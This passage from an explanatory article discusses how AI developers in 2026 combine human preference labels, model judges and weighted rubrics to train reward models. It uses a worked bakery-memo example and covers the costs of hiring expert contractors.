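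Researchers also still use older human datasets. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took about 109,000 preference pairs from four datasets, including HelpSteer3. A large Qwen model wrote criteria for each pair, a verdict on each criterion and an overall winner. The researchers kept an example only if the model's winner matched the original label. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same four sources and filter in *RIGHTDIFF*.

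The filter removes many mistakes by both annotators and the model. But it also removes pairs where the annotators noticed something the model missed, and those may be the most valuable human labels in the set.

The researchers in the first of these projects also used HelpSteer3 to test the finished reward model. They had another model turn annotators' written feedback into reference verdicts on separate criteria. The reward model picked the right overall winner 77% of the time but judged individual criteria correctly only 66% of the time. A version trained only to pick the winner got 75% of winners right, but that training lowered its accuracy on the criteria from 59% to 54%. The researchers could not have found this drop with a dataset that recorded only winners.

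### From comparisons to rubrics

A comparison applies to two particular responses, which become less relevant as the model being trained changes. A rubric lists criteria for one task, and a grader model can use it to grade any number of responses, including ones from later versions of the trained model.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, calculate the score as

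rubric score = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of weights

The grade for each criterion is 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. Suppose a bakery owner asks for a memo on whether to buy a second oven, and an accountant writes three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the price with the expected extra profit | 5 | Yes | Partly |
| Names an important risk | 3 | Yes | Yes |
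| Gives a clear recommendation | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric score | | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Memo A calculates that the oven would pay for itself in two years, warns that demand could fall, and recommends buying it. Memo B gives only a rough profit estimate, but it notes that, according to the owner's figures, the current oven is idle every afternoon, so the bakery could bake more without buying anything. Memo B is much more useful, but it loses because the accountant did not think to include a criterion about alternatives. Training on this rubric would teach the model to write more memos like A.

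Weng and colleagues reduce this problem by having a model also score the whole response out of 10. If they give both scores equal weight, and the model gives memo A a 4 and memo B a 9, the totals become

A: (1.00 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70

B: (0.75 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.83

Memo B now wins, but only if the judge notices the idle oven. If a program can check a requirement in the prompt, such as a word limit, they add a third score for it.

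They had GPT-5 write the rubrics and collected no human preferences. Using the combined score raised a Qwen judge from 80.0 to 85.1 on RewardBench 2, slightly above a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's 84.1. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model led by 92.8 to 91.1. The Qwen judge was several times larger, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and synthetic labels. Both tests also contain many questions about facts, mathematics and safety, so the results are less informative about taste.

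AI companies still pay professionals to judge this kind of work. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's contractors using detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists doctors, cooks and osteopaths among the people Mercor pays to train models. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more as of late November 2026.

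At that rate, a rubric that takes three hours to write would cost $450, including the vendor's charge. The same money would buy 18 ten-minute comparisons by a specialist. If a model uses the rubric to grade 10,000 responses, the expert's work costs 4.5 cents per response, but a mistake in the rubric affects all 10,000 grades.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI still used human contractors in 2026, and Google did in 2025, but their public documents don't show what share of their labels comes from models.

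NVIDIA still collected new preferences for Nemotron 3.5. For its earlier Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues put preference training before training on mathematics and code, and found that it improved reasoning as well as style. They think this is partly because it made responses less wordy. Preference data can therefore be useful even for a model meant mainly for reasoning.

Weng and colleagues cite 2026 reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics, generative reward models and programs to score responses. Either an expert or a model could write a rubric, so the use of rubrics doesn't show how much human work went into the training.

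### Fewer comparisons, but not necessarily less work

People's share of the labels will probably keep falling. Judges are very cheap and still improving, as the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests. A small verified set can guide millions of labels, and checking a judge takes few human labels. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, 1,000 human judgments are enough to measure that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Those judgments cost $7,500 whether the judge labels 50,000 pairs or 50 million.

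But people have to make those 1,000 judgments, because without them a lab cannot tell whether a judge favors bold text more than its users do. A new topic, such as a recently introduced tax rule, may also have no earlier labels to guide the judge. Judgments about values are harder still to automate. In the Community Alignment study, models expressed a much narrower range of values than people did. If judges are equally uniform, using them to label everything could make models even more alike.

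Human work can also increase while the number of comparisons falls. Suppose a lab cuts its comparisons from 50,000 to 10,000, at ten minutes each, and commissions 3,000 rubrics that take three hours each. Total working time rises from about 8,300 hours to 10,700, and much of the work moves from general annotators to specialists, who cost more per hour.

The market seems to be moving in this direction. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion as AI companies hired lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade answers. This growth shows that demand for expert judgment is strong now, but it may not last. Models can already write rubrics, so experts may end up correcting a model's criteria instead of writing their own.
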